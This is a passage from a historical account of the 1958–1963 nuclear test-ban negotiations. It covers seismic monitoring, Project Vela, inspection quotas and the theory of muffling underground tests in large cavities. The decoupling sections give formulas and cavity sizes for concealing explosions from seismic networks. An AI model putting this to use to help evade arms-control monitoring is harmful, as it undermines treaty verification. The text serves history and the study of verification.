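| Network | 5 kt and above | 10 kt and above | 20 kt and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated by the experts in 1958 | 20–100 | not given | not given |
| Same network, using Hardtack II data | 1,500 | 400 | 60 |
| With improvements possible in 1959 | 300 | 40 | 15 |

Existing technology could thus rule out four-fifths of the newly suspicious earthquakes at 5 kt, but the remaining 300 were still at least three times as many as the experts had expected. At 10 kt, the improved network would leave only 40.

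The panel hoped that research would close the rest of the gap. Richards and Zavales put the proposed budget at about $18 million a year for better instruments and research, plus $12 million in each of two years for experimental chemical and nuclear explosions. Jacobson and Stein give a somewhat lower total of about $53 million over two years. Before 1960, US support for pure seismology had been about $0.7 million a year.

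In January, Herter had wanted to send the panel's preliminary findings to the Soviet delegation as soon as possible, to show that the United States was looking for solutions. Wadsworth summarised its conclusions in Geneva in April, but the United States did not submit the reports themselves until 12 June. For the first three months, the United States had officially told the Soviet delegation about the problem but not about the remedies. This made it easier to suspect that the Americans were using the data to block a treaty, though it does not prove that they were.

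### The Soviet objections

For most of 1959 the Soviet government refused to discuss the new data. Tsarapkin argued that the experts' report was the agreed basis for the talks, and that there would always be new findings, which should be left to the future control organisation. He was confident that science would make detection easier. He was broadly right about that, but it did not justify ignoring an error in the estimates the treaty would rest on.

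In January two Soviet scientists published a more technical reply in *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper. They correctly pointed out that the change in Rainier's magnitude was smaller than the margin of error. They also complained that the instruments did not match the experts' specifications and that the temporary stations were inferior to the permanent ones. American scientists disagreed about the temporary stations. Romney told the Senate subcommittee that they had better equipment on average than permanent stations at similar distances, while Bethe said they were generally not as good.

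In November the Soviet government finally agreed to a meeting of scientists, called Technical Working Group II. The group met from 25 November to 18 December 1959 and also considered the theory that a large cavity could muffle an explosion. Fisk again led the American delegation, and Fedorov the Soviet one.

Part of the argument about instruments arose because the English and Russian versions of the 1958 report could be read as specifying different seismographs. The Americans built one to the Soviet reading and set it up in Oklahoma beside an instrument like those used for Hardtack II. A small earthquake occurred within eight hours, and the seismograph built to the Soviet reading recorded its first motion much less clearly than the other instrument did. The Soviet scientists still argued that the Hardtack II records were irrelevant because the instruments did not match the specification exactly.

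The Soviet scientists had better criticisms of the magnitudes. Fewer than 30 of the stations that recorded Logan and Blanca had instruments calibrated well enough to measure magnitude, and their readings varied widely. Many of the low readings came from the "shadow zone", roughly 1,000 to 2,000 km from an explosion. Seismic waves arrive there weak or not at all, because a layer deep in the Earth slows them and spreads them out. The Soviet scientists wanted to exclude stations in this zone because the weak signals reflected the structure of the Earth rather than the size of the explosion. The Americans insisted on using every reading.

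Both positions had merit. The Americans had good reason to include stations with weak signals, because ignoring them had caused the error over Rainier. But unless analysts corrected properly for the shadow zone, including those stations would lead them to underestimate an explosion's magnitude and overestimate the number of earthquakes resembling it. The relation published in 1981 gives magnitudes of about 4.5 for Logan and 5.0 for Blanca, against American estimates of 4.4 and 4.8. These differences are small compared with the scatter, but they are in the direction the Soviet scientists expected.

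The Soviet delegation concluded from the same records that fewer earthquakes would resemble a given explosion than the experts had thought in 1958, while the Americans concluded that more would. Barth's argument about science and politics rests mainly on this split, and political pressure was strong. Jacobson and Stein infer that the Soviet scientists could not accept any statement that the network was weaker than it had seemed in 1958. The Americans had no comparable instructions, but Fisk said that they had tried to be as "conservative" as possible. The British accepted most of the American conclusions, but not those on magnitude and the number of equivalent earthquakes. Their disagreement with an ally suggests that the evidence for those conclusions was weak.

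The scientists also failed to agree on which events should be open to inspection. The Americans calculated that the Soviet criteria would have classified Logan and Blanca as earthquakes. Fedorov objected that the American criteria would leave most recorded events under suspicion, and the Americans agreed that this was true, given what was then known. The three delegations agreed on some technical improvements and attached separate statements on everything else.

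Ten days later Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, blamed "politically guided Soviet experts" and called their statement "technically unsupportable". This was a reasonable description of their argument about the instruments but unfair to their doubts about the magnitudes.

### A treaty limit at magnitude 4.75

On 11 February 1960 the United States proposed a treaty that would avoid the dispute over small events by banning underground tests only if they produced signals of magnitude 4.75 or above. American officials took this limit to mean about 19 or 20 kt, roughly the yield at which they now expected the network to perform as the experts had promised at 5 kt. The treaty would therefore keep about the same standard of reliability but prohibit fewer tests. Joint research would then allow the parties to lower the limit.

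The United States also accepted a limit on the number of inspections. Inspectors would visit 30 percent of unidentified events or, if the two sides could not agree on how to identify earthquakes, 20 percent of all the events the network located. American officials expected either rule to produce about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. Under the 20 percent rule, that implies about 100 events a year above magnitude 4.75, but the Office of Technology Assessment's later counts suggest there were about 40.

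Tsarapkin objected that the two sides had just failed to agree on how to measure magnitude, and that the treaty would let smaller tests continue. But on 19 March the Soviet Union accepted the 4.75 limit and joint research, on condition that all sides also suspend tests below the limit. It did not accept the American formula for inspections.

Neither government knew how unequal this limit would have been. Based on the later relations between seismic magnitude and yield, it would have allowed explosions about four times as large in Nevada as at Semipalatinsk, where the Soviet Union had not yet tested underground.

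An early hint of this difference came on 3 March 1960, when Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia, now Kyrgyzstan. They reported that its seismic waves matched those of a 5 kt nuclear explosion under Rainier's conditions. Richards and Zavales consider this plausible, since they would expect both explosions to have a magnitude of about 4.5. But Albert Latter, a RAND physicist working on ways to conceal tests, said at the time that he did not accept the report because it came without "any confirmatory details".

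## The theory that a large cavity could muffle a nuclear test (1959–1960)

While governments argued over the Nevada data, physicists at RAND were studying how far a tester could deliberately weaken a seismic signal, a possibility the 1958 experts had hardly considered. Barth traces the work to a suggestion by Teller in 1958. Albert Latter, whose brother Richard had helped design the 650-station network, wrote *A Method of Concealing Underground Nuclear Explosions* with his colleagues LeLevier, Martinelli and McMillan. RAND issued the report on 30 March 1959, and a journal version followed in 1961. The four physicists calculated that a bomb in a large enough cavity would produce a seismic signal about 300 times weaker than the same bomb coupled to Nevada rock.

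Brown and Bethe had already warned, in an appendix to the Bethe Panel's report titled *Concealment and Detection of Nuclear Tests Underground*, that burying a test to avoid fallout might also be the most effective way to conceal it. Bethe nevertheless doubted decoupling in 1958, before the new theory convinced him.

### Why a cavity weakens the signal

The shock wave from a coupled bomb melts and crushes the surrounding rock and pushes it outward. The strength of the slow waves that reach distant stations depends on how much rock the explosion displaces. At Rainier, the ground 110 metres from the bomb moved outward by 15 cm. If it moved equally in every direction, the explosion displaced about 23,000 cubic metres of rock.

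In a large cavity, most of the bomb's energy heats the gas. The hot gas presses on the wall, but if the pressure is low enough, the rock responds elastically, like a very stiff spring, and does not break or deform permanently.

A short calculation shows how much this reduces the signal. If the energy W spreads evenly through a spherical cavity of radius a, the pressure on the wall is

p = 3(γ − 1)W / (4πa³)

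where γ is a property of the gas. An elastic wall under this pressure moves outward by pa/(4μ), where μ is the stiffness of the rock. Multiplying that distance by the area of the wall, 4πa², gives the volume of rock displaced:

ΔV = πpa³/μ = 3(γ − 1)W / (4μ)

The cavity's radius cancels out of the formula because a bigger cavity has a lower pressure but a larger wall for the gas to push against. Once the cavity is big enough for the rock to stay elastic, making it bigger does not weaken the signal further. The signal is also proportional to the energy released.

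Murphey (1960), in *Particle Motions Near Explosions in Halite*, a report on experiments in rock salt, used rounded values of 1.2 for γ and 100,000 atmospheres for μ. With these values, a 1.7 kt explosion, the same size as Rainier, would displace about 107 cubic metres, roughly 210 times less than Rainier did. The RAND physicists also allowed for the different speeds of sound in salt and in Nevada tuff, and got a factor of 300.

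### How large the cavity must be

The remaining question is how much pressure the rock can take. Rock is strong when squeezed but weak when stretched. The weight of the ground above squeezes the wall of a deep cavity, and the gas must not push back so hard that the wall goes into tension and cracks. Seismologists call the usual safety limit the Latter criterion. The National Research Council's *Dealing with Evasive Underground Nuclear Testing* (2012) gives it as

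p ≤ 0.5ρgh

where ρ is the density of the rock, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the depth. The pressure on the wall must be no more than half the pressure from the overlying rock.

The required volume is therefore proportional to the yield and inversely proportional to the depth. At a given depth, the radius grows only as the cube root of the yield, so eight times the yield needs twice the radius. According to the National Research Council, a 5 kt explosion in salt about 900 metres down would need a cavity 73 metres across. At the same depth, 1 kt would need a cavity about 43 metres across, and 100 kt would need one about 200 metres across.

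The type of rock also matters. If the gas forced open cracks in the wall, the cavity would expand much further and produce a larger signal. The Berkner Panel, which studied the theory as well as ways to improve the network, admitted that it was "entirely ignorant" of how common such cracks were. It suggested that salt might be unusually free of them, and most of the later experiments were in salt.

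### What the factors measure

A decoupling factor is a ratio of wave amplitudes, so its logarithm gives the loss in magnitude. Under the Nevada relation published in 1981, a coupled 5 kt explosion has a magnitude of about 4.5. The table shows how much decoupling would weaken that signal for factors of 10 (the Berkner Panel's cautious estimate), about 70 (measured by American scientists in a 1966 nuclear test), and 300 (RAND's figure).

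| Decoupling factor | Magnitude lost | Magnitude of the 5 kt explosion | Coupled explosion with the same signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 500 tons |
| 70 | 1.85 | 2.6 | About 70 tons |
| 300 | 2.5 | 2.0 | About 17 tons |

Even the smallest decoupling factor would make monitoring much harder, because more than seven times as many earthquakes on Soviet land reach magnitude 3.5 as reach 4.5.

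The last column assumes that the two explosions are at the same depth, where amplitude is proportional to yield. A tenfold drop in amplitude is then also a tenfold drop in apparent yield, and writers often switch between the two. For example, the Berkner Panel's factor of ten referred to the seismic signal, but Richards and Zavales report it as a reduction in apparent yield. With b = 0.75, the value for most past tests, a tenfold drop in amplitude would correspond to a 22-fold drop in apparent yield.

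Decoupling factors are comparable only if they use the same kind of coupled explosion as a reference. RAND's factor of 300 compares the amplitude from an explosion in a salt cavity with that from a coupled explosion in tuff, so it combines the effect of the cavity with the difference between the rocks. The factor of 70 uses a coupled explosion in salt as the reference.

According to *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian*, the panel met on 5 and 6 March 1959, before RAND issued its report. Latter and Bethe were members. One of the panel's own two estimates, a theoretical calculation, was that a cavity in hard rock would make the signal 700 times weaker than under Rainier conditions. Taken at face value, this meant that a network able to detect a 5 kt explosion could miss one of 3.5 megatons, although the panel thought the size and cost of the hole would make such a test very difficult.

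The panel was much more cautious, concluding only that a suitable chamber could reduce the signal "by a factor of ten or more" and that experiments would have to show how much more. As evidence, it cited two Hardtack II explosions of about the same yield, Evans and Tamalpais. The signal from Evans was ten times weaker, although nobody had tried to weaken it. The comparison showed how much the signal could vary with the circumstances of a test, but it did not test the effect of a large cavity.

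The panel had good reason for caution. Its theory predicted a ground shock about 30 times smaller than that observed from explosions in the open air, even though such explosions should couple poorly to the ground. The members called this a paradox that needed clearing up. A likely explanation is that the shock from an air burst sweeps along the ground at nearly the speed of surface waves and feeds energy into them, which would not happen in a sealed cavity. The panel also pointed out that nobody had calculated the surface waves from a decoupled explosion.

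### Why muffling works less well at high frequencies

A cavity suppresses slow vibrations much more than fast ones. A coupled explosion crushes a wide zone of rock, which acts as one large source of waves. Large sources produce slow vibrations better than fast ones, so the signal falls off above what seismologists call the corner frequency. The cavity for a decoupled explosion is smaller than that crushed zone, so the explosion's signal has a higher corner frequency.

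The National Research Council puts the corner frequency of a 10 kt explosion at 2 vibrations a second (2 Hz) if it is coupled and 12.5 Hz if it is decoupled. Between these frequencies, the coupled signal falls while the decoupled one stays nearly level, so the gap between them narrows. A decoupling factor of 70 at low frequencies drops to about 15 at 10 Hz.

This gave monitors a partial answer to the theory. The network the experts proposed in 1958 relied on stations more than 2,000 km from an explosion, which mostly received frequencies below 1 Hz, the range a cavity muffles most effectively. The Berkner Panel's proposed unmanned stations would have responded to about 10 Hz. For a signal resembling a 1 kt explosion, the panel calculated that its theoretical decoupling factor would fall from 700 to 350 at those stations. Halving the factor would not have defeated the method, but the stations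 would also have detected much smaller signals.

### Bethe and Latter present the theory at Geneva

The American delegation brought the theory to Technical Working Group II in late 1959. Panofsky (2005) recalled in *An Episode among the Many Contributions of Hans Bethe to Physics* that the president's science advisers had insisted on presenting the new findings. The advisers expected the findings to become public anyway and feared that the country would lose scientific credibility if it had kept silent.

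The delegation asked Bethe to explain what everyone called the "big hole". Latter, who also spoke for the theory, openly opposed a test ban and had written a book with Teller, whereas Bethe was known to favour a ban. His colleagues hoped that his reputation would convince the Soviet scientists that the problem was real and that the Americans were not trying to wreck the negotiations.

Fedorov at first refused to discuss the subject. When the Americans insisted, the seismologist Konstantin Goubkin argued that a large cavity would have almost no effect on the signal, and his colleague Mikhail Sadovsky suggested that it might even make it stronger. According to Barth, who worked from the verbatim records, the argument became personal, and Fedorov asked why Latter had come: "To help us finish with the testing of weapons or to prevent that?"

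Accounts of the final Soviet position differ. Barth writes that the Soviet scientists rejected the theory as speculation and an act of faith. According to Richards and Zavales, the Soviet scientists conceded after several meetings that it was valid in theory but said there was no proof it would work in practice. Panofsky remembered them as stunned, but not as disputing the physics. The accounts may differ partly because they describe different stages of the argument, and Panofsky was writing more than 45 years later.

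Experiments over the following months confirmed that Goubkin and Sadovsky were wrong. The demand for practical proof was more reasonable. The British delegation reported on a few small TNT explosions in cavities that summer, which seemed to support the theory, but nobody had tested it with a nuclear explosion or built a cavity of the necessary size.

The Soviet delegates also asked why a country that was serious about an agreement would spend time and money on ways to get around it. Bethe later acknowledged how insulting the theory must have seemed, since it implied that the Americans thought the Soviet Union capable of cheating on a massive scale. Still, a government that intends to rely on a treaty needs to know how the other side could evade it. Teller could now support his complaint about the 1958 conference with a specific method of evasion, which a prominent supporter of a ban had found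 sound. Soviet suspicion was understandable because the theory came from opponents of a ban, but its origin did not affect whether the physics was correct.

Panofsky identified a more debatable assumption behind the theory, that the Soviet Union would do whatever it was able to do. Teller's associates had also proposed that a cheat could test in space, perhaps behind the moon. Panofsky chaired a panel on that idea, with Bethe and Teller as members. The panel accepted that such tests were feasible, then estimated how much money and manpower they would take. It unanimously endorsed a report which implied that the United States might be better off if the Soviet Union diverted so much effort from its other military programmes.

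A similar assessment of decoupling would have needed to cover the cost of the cavity, the chance of hiding the work and the value of the test. The RAND theory addressed only the seismic signal. In 1959 Brown thought a big enough hole would clearly muffle an explosion. He wanted to know whether anyone could make such a hole, what it would cost, and what would happen if the rock did not stay elastic. The scientists at Geneva could not agree on any way to counter the method.

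### The British trials

The Berkner Panel had warned that a full evaluation of the theory would probably require nuclear explosions, but the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing. In July 1959 the head of the AEC wanted one decoupled and one coupled nuclear test, with results by mid-1960. No decoupled nuclear test took place until 1966, so the first experiments used conventional explosives.

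Britain and the United States each ran a programme of tests. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Parliament in July 1959 that one set of tests would not be enough because the results might depend on local geology (Hansard, *Nuclear Tests*). British scientists began with a simple trial in clay. They made a hole with a 65-pound (29 kg) charge, then hung a 2-pound charge inside it and fired that. The second signal was weaker by about the amount they had predicted.

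Subterranea Britannica's *Operation Orpheus* describes the larger trials that followed, first with small charges in a Cornish mine and then at Greenside Mine in Cumbria. At Greenside, the team planned to compare a charge of about 1,365 kg in an egg-shaped chamber with a coupled charge of about 525 kg. They chose these sizes so that the two signals would be similar if decoupling worked as predicted. The Geneva talks put them under pressure to hurry, and they settled for a cruder experiment than they had planned.

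They fired the larger charge on 19 December 1959, the day after Technical Working Group II ended, so the group's scientists could not have considered the result. A station 37 km away recorded nothing. The blast wrecked the firing equipment for the coupled charge, and two miners died of gas poisoning in January, the night before the rescheduled second firing. The team set off the coupled charge on 29 April 1960. It contained less than half as much explosive but produced a much larger signal, and the scientists estimated a decoupling factor between 10 and 30.

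This was well below RAND's 300, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Both Greenside explosions were in the same hard volcanic rock, so the result did not include the extra reduction RAND had expected from comparing salt with tuff. The pressure in the chamber was also about equal to that of the overlying rock, twice the limit in the Latter criterion.

### Project Cowboy

The American experiments, Project Cowboy, took place about 240 metres underground in a salt mine near Winnfield, Louisiana. Richards and Zavales date them to March 1960, but Murphey records explosions from 17 December 1959 to 4 March 1960, so the series had only just begun when the scientists at Geneva finished their work.

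The teams fired eight charges in two spherical cavities, 3.7 and 9.1 metres across, and nine coupled charges. The charges ranged from 9 kg to about 860 kg. Comparing similar charges in the same rock let the scientists isolate the effect of the cavity. They also overloaded the smaller sphere to see what happened when the wall no longer behaved elastically.

Four reports analysed the results. All the factors below refer to amplitude and compare salt with salt.

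| Analysis | Wall elastic | Smaller cavity overloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Latter | About 120 | About 30, then about 15 with twice the charge |
| *Use of Large Cavities* | 100 | 30 and 10 |
| Adams and Allen | About 100 | 20 |
| Murphey | 40–100 | About 15 |

Much of the variation comes from differences in measurement. Murphey worked mainly from instruments within about 150 metres of the charges and had to estimate what distant stations would have recorded. *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions*, an analysis from the weapons laboratory at Livermore, relied mainly on seismic records from 4 to 7 km away. The laboratory's final report, *Project Cowboy* (Adams and Allen, 1960), covered measurements out to 100 km. Adams and Allen noted that a result of about 100 was close to the factor of 132 that the theory had predicted.

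*Concealment of Underground Explosions* (Latter, 1960) nevertheless kept 300 as the best estimate for the Geneva network. Latter argued that a coupled explosion in tuff produces waves two or three times as large as one in salt, and that multiplying the measured factor of 120 by this ratio gives about 300. But Cowboy had tested only salt, so Latter inferred the difference between the rocks from the theory he was defending. The experiments confirmed decoupling much more directly than they confirmed the figure of 300.

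In the overloaded cavity, decoupling weakened gradually once the wall stopped behaving elastically. This surprised Latter, who, like others, had suspected that it would fail completely. A charge about fifteen times the elastic limit still gave a decoupling factor of 30. Latter concluded that a tester could fire 20 kt in a cavity meant for 1 or 2 kt, that cavities of this size already existed, and that the Geneva network would not detect the explosion.

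The scientists disagreed about how much small chemical explosions could show about nuclear ones. Latter thought the brief shock on the wall would be less damaging in a nuclear explosion, so an overloaded cavity would probably muffle a nuclear explosion more than the Cowboy tests indicated. Murphey did not think the results could support any figure for nuclear explosions. A coupled nuclear explosion begins at a far higher pressure than a chemical one, and this pressure rises with yield, so results from one size cannot simply be applied to another. The pressure on a cavity wall would also build up and fade differently in a nuclear explosion.

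Later evidence supported Murphey's caution. The nuclear test in 1966 gave a factor of about 70, lower than most of the Cowboy estimates, and a Soviet nuclear explosion in an overloaded cavity in 1976 gave a factor of only 12 to 15. By early 1960, however, the experiments had answered the Soviet objection that decoupling might not work at all, and anyone proposing a test ban had to take decoupling into account, at least for small explosions.

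### The claim about 100 kilotons

Latter's most alarming claim was that the method would work for very large tests. He wrote that unnamed "expert construction engineers" considered it feasible to build cavities for 100 kt explosions, and that the Geneva network would not even detect such an explosion. Richards and Zavales mention studies from the same period that concluded the technology for making such cavities in salt already existed.

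Under the Latter criterion, muffling a 100 kt explosion at a depth of about 900 metres would require a cavity of around 4 million cubic metres. The Berkner Panel had assumed a lower safe pressure, which would raise the figure to about 15 million. Panofsky called the theory "undeniably correct" but questioned how anyone could build a cavity more than 100 metres across without being noticed, or keep it from collapsing. In 2012 the National Research Council reported that experts generally agreed decoupling was impractical above 10 kt.

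The claim that the network would miss the explosion was also too strong. The National Research Council estimated from later nuclear tests in Kazakhstan that a fully decoupled 10 kt explosion in salt there would have a magnitude of 3.4. A decoupled 100 kt explosion would have a magnitude of about 4.4, well above the detection limit that Richards and Zavales give for the 1958 network. The network should therefore have detected such an explosion at that site, although analysts would still have had to distinguish it from an earthquake. Latter could not have known these figures in 1960, when American seismologists thought the network was much less sensitive.

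His claim also exposed a weakness in the magnitude 4.75 limit that the United States had proposed the month before, because a 100 kt explosion muffled to magnitude 4.4 would have been legal.

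## Project Vela, inspection quotas and the partial ban (1960–1963)

In early 1960, the argument over underground tests still rested on three nuclear explosions in Nevada, and the United States began paying for much better evidence. The results arrived while diplomats were bargaining over how many times a year foreign inspectors could enter the Soviet Union, so we can check how far the American demands followed the evidence.

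### A budget for seismology

The US Defense Department set up the research programme, Project Vela, in September 1959 and assigned it to its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA). One part, Vela Uniform, covered underground explosions. The other two covered explosions high in the atmosphere and in space, one from the ground and the other with satellites, first launched in 1963, according to DARPA's *Vela*. The National Academies' *Research Support History* gives the programme's goals as detecting smaller explosions, identifying them reliably and developing techniques for on-site inspection, which also required more accurate locations.

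In May 1960 Eisenhower announced a large expansion of seismic research. *Vela Uniform* (Bates 1961) put spending at $10 million in the first year and an annual rate of about $66 million in the second. Jacobson and Stein give a lower total of about $51 million for the two years. Even the lower figure averages more than 35 times the $0.7 million a year that pure seismology had received before, although part of the money paid for drilling and explosions. By 1970 the government had spent $202 million on seismology for test monitoring.

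The best-known result was the Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network. The US Coast and Geodetic Survey offered modern instruments to observatories and universities and asked only for copies of their records. About 125 stations eventually took part. Each had six seismometers, three for fast vibrations and three for slow ones, according to the National Academies' *The Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network*. The gap between the two ranges kept out much of the Earth's constant background motion. Every record began and ended with a calibration pulse, so analysts could work out exactly how the instrument had responded and compare stations. This dealt with one of the better Soviet objections to the 1958 records.

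Vela officials insisted that the network was for collecting earthquake statistics, not for detecting Soviet tests. It would obviously record both, and according to *Seismograph Diplomacy*, the United States did not tell the participating countries the network's full surveillance purpose. The network also served basic science, and its records later helped establish the theory of plate tectonics.

ARPA also planned seven stations in the United States designed to detect Soviet explosions. The first, at Fort Sill in Oklahoma, was a prototype of the control post that the experts had recommended in 1958. It began operating in October 1960, and by the following July it appeared able to detect most events of magnitude 4 from more than 3,200 km away. American scientists took this to mean explosions of about 1 kt, though they could begin to identify events only when the yield approached 5 kt. The station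 did better than expected because waves that travelled beyond the shadow zone were more useful than the scientists had thought. This suggested that monitors could do more from outside Soviet territory than the 1958 experts had assumed.

For its first two years, Vela had no new nuclear explosions to study. The Soviet Union abandoned its part in the joint research after a summit collapsed in May 1960 over the shooting down of an American U-2 spy plane. It also feared that the United States would use Vela's planned nuclear explosions to develop weapons, and demanded to see inside the devices. In July the Americans suggested that each country put some obsolete bombs into a common pool that all could inspect. Tsarapkin replied that the Soviet Union would contribute none, and the United States postponed the explosions. The Soviet suspicion had some basis. Richards and Zavales report that the Defense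 Department planned to combine these supposedly seismic experiments with studies of weapons effects.

The shortage of data ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and the United States followed. By mid-1962 the Americans had carried out 43 underground tests.

### What Vela found

The Soviet Union turned out to have far fewer earthquakes than American officials had believed. Extrapolating from records for 1932 and 1936, they had estimated about 100 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75 and 600 above 4.0. Newer and fuller records reduced these estimates to about 40 and 170, close to the counts the Office of Technology Assessment published in 1988. American officials now expected only 10 to 15 unidentified events a year above magnitude 4.75.

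Instruments improved too. Seismometers in deep boreholes recorded signals five to ten times more clearly against the background noise, roughly what the Berkner Panel had hoped for. Better filtering increased the sensitivity of arrays more than scientists had thought possible, and seismometers on the ocean floor looked promising.

The results from Gnome were more mixed. On 10 December 1961 the United States set off this coupled explosion about 365 metres down in salt near Carlsbad, New Mexico. Jacobson and Stein give its yield as 5 kt, and Richards and Zavales as 3 kt. American scientists had expected, based on the Cowboy experiments, that its signal would be about two and a half times weaker than that of the same explosion in tuff. Instead, the signal was several times stronger than that of Logan, a 5 kt explosion in tuff, and stations in Sweden, Finland and Japan recorded it.

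Gnome did not disprove decoupling, because the bomb was in close contact with the rock, but many people thought it had, because discussions of decoupling usually involved cavities in salt. It did undermine Albert Latter's factor of 300, which depended on salt giving weaker signals than tuff, because Gnome suggested the opposite. The comparison was imperfect, since the waves from New Mexico and Nevada also passed through different rock on their way to distant stations. Richards and Zavales regard Gnome as the first clear sign to the Americans that the relation between magnitude and yield varied greatly from region to region. This cast doubt on estimates, such as Romney's in 1959, that applied Nevada figures to the Soviet Union.

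The bad news from Gnome was that American scientists could not locate the explosion accurately from its seismic signals. Seismic waves moved through the crust at different speeds in different regions, and analysts had not allowed for this. They estimated that the explosion was about 130 km deep. If they had not known it was a bomb, they would have called it an earthquake, because nobody could bury a bomb that deep. They also misplaced it on the map, and the real site lay outside the area that inspectors would have been allowed to search. Jacobson and Stein base that area on the American inspection rules, while Richards and Zavales use a Soviet proposal for 200 square kilometres.

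This was a serious failure, because depth had seemed one of the safest ways to identify an earthquake. Stations abroad avoided the mistake only because the United States had announced the time and place in advance. Seismologists can correct for differences in wave speed once they have recorded an explosion at a known place in the region. But the United States could not set off calibration explosions in the Soviet Union, so it would have been hard to know how far to trust corrections there.

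Tests in alluvium, a loose sediment, produced signals only a seventh as large as those from tests in tuff and a fourteenth as large as those from tests in granite, so a tester could weaken the signal considerably without digging a large cavity. In 1962 the Kennedy administration's new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimated that a system using national stations could detect explosions down to 1 kt in granite, 2 kt in tuff and 14 kt in alluvium. However, an explosion in alluvium was likely to leave a visible crater.

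Other countries' tests also showed what monitors could do from a distance. On 11 October 1961 the Soviet Union carried out its first underground nuclear test, at Semipalatinsk. Its magnitude was about 4.8, which implies a yield of roughly 3 kt under the magnitude-yield relation published in 1992. Six stations of the new worldwide network and one in Sweden recorded the explosion, and seismologists apparently identified it as nuclear, but hardly anyone heard about this. The public did hear about a much larger Soviet test on 2 February 1962, which the US government announced the same day. Supporters of a ban took its rapid detection as good news, though at 40 to 50 kt it was much easier to detect than the October test.

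Jacobson and Stein conclude that the United States first began to have adequate technical information for its negotiating position in the spring of 1962. On balance, the information made detection look easier than it had in 1958. Identification had improved less, so the United States still wanted inspections.

### From 20 inspections to seven

The negotiators bargained over seismic stations on Soviet territory and over visits by inspectors to the sites of suspicious events. The table lists the two separately.

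| Date | Inspections a year in the Soviet Union | Stations on Soviet territory |
|---|---|---|
| May–August 1960 | US: about 20; Soviet: 3 | Staffed control posts. US: 21; Soviet: 15 |
| March–May 1961 | US: 20, then 12–20 depending on the number of seismic events; Soviet: 3 | Staffed control posts. US: 19 |
| November 1961 | Soviet: none | Soviet: national systems only |
| October–December 1962 | US: 8–10; Soviet: 2–3 | US: 8–10 posts with local staff; Soviet: 3 automatic stations |
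| January–February 1963 | US: 8–10, then 7; Soviet: 2–3 | Automatic stations. US: 10, then 7; Soviet: 3 |
| June–July 1963 | Soviet: none | Soviet: automatic stations still acceptable |

The automatic stations were sealed instruments, soon nicknamed black boxes. Three American and three Soviet scientists proposed them in September 1962 at a Pugwash conference, one of a series of meetings between Eastern and Western scientists. By early 1963 the two countries had agreed that each would run its own ordinary stations, with black boxes as a supplement. In agreeing to this, the United States gave up the internationally staffed posts that were central to the 1958 plan.

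The drop in the number of inspections fits the new earthquake counts quite well. The American rule of 1960, to inspect 20 percent of all located events above magnitude 4.75, gives eight inspections for 40 earthquakes, which is at the lower end of the American demand in late 1962. The alternative rule, to inspect 30 percent of unidentified events, gives three to five inspections for 10 to 15 such events, which is close to the Soviet offer.

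But those rules were for a treaty that permitted smaller tests. In the spring of 1962 the United States dropped the magnitude 4.75 limit and asked for a ban on tests of every size. Inspectors would also have to deal with suspicious events below 4.75, where earthquakes were more numerous and harder to identify. The United States had therefore eased its demands, since it was asking for fewer inspections under a treaty that was harder to verify.

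The two sides came closest to agreement in the winter of 1962–63, after the Cuban missile crisis had made both more interested in a settlement. On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering two or three inspections a year. He said he believed this would be enough because, according to his letter, the chief American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four would do. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. Soviet delegates later also cited an October conversation in which Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had urged the Soviet Union to accept a small number of inspections and told Fedorov he was confident that the United States would then lower its demand. The American delegates never denied the Soviet account, and some American officials conceded that there might have been an honest misunderstanding.

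Khrushchev said afterwards that he had persuaded his Council of Ministers to accept three inspections and felt betrayed when the Americans asked for more. In February 1963 the United States reduced its demand to seven. Wiesner thought five would be enough, and Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, report that Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on how inspections would work.

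Seven inspections a year would have given a much better chance than three of visiting the site of a secret test. Suppose 15 events a year remain unidentified, three of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose which to visit at random. With three inspections, they have a 52 percent chance of visiting at least one of the tests. With seven, the chance is 88 percent. If there is only one secret test, the chances are 20 and 47 percent. In practice, inspectors would choose the most suspicious events, which would improve their odds, but they might also visit the right place and find nothing. William Foster, who headed the arms control agency, also objected that under a quota of three, a government would have to save one or two inspections until late in the year to keep deterring the other side, so for most of the year it could use only one.

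The conditions of inspections mattered as much as their number. By April 1963 the Western powers had proposed that each team could search up to 500 square kilometres of the host country for up to six weeks, with extra time for drilling. The other side would supply the team's leader and more than half of its technical staff. To guard against spying, the host country could fly the team in by a route it chose, and the Western powers were willing to let it exclude sensitive military sites. The Soviet delegates refused to discuss any of these conditions until the West accepted the Soviet number. Jacobson and Stein suggest that the disagreement may therefore have been much wider than the gap between three and seven inspections.

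### The hearings of 1963 and the partial ban

In Washington, opponents thought Kennedy had already conceded too much. House Republicans set up a committee on nuclear testing, which published papers by critical scientists. In the first, Teller argued that accepting the Soviet terms would amount to a moratorium without policing.

In March 1963 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held hearings on verification. Romney testified that the proposed system could detect most explosions down to 1 kt in granite, 2 to 6 kt in tuff and 20 kt in alluvium. But he also said that decoupling could weaken the signal by a factor of 200, so a 20 kt explosion in a large enough cavity would look like one of 100 tons. That factor was about twice what most analyses of the Cowboy experiments had found and, unlike his detection limits, was not based on recent nuclear tests.

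The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, rejected the American proposal that summer as "not consistent with the national security". They considered seven inspections too few to deter cheating and the search areas too small. They also objected that the treaty would ban even tests with "essentially no probability of detection", and wanted it to permit tests below a realistic detection limit.

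By then the Soviet Union had withdrawn its offer of inspections. On 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept a treaty banning tests only in the atmosphere, space and the sea, and for the first time he did not also demand a moratorium on underground tests. The United States and Britain had proposed a similar treaty in August 1962, so the remaining differences were small. When negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July, the Western delegates tried once more for a comprehensive ban. They had brought the seismologist Frank Press, but their hosts told them every Soviet seismologist was out of town or busy. The Western delegates gave up on a comprehensive ban after a few days.

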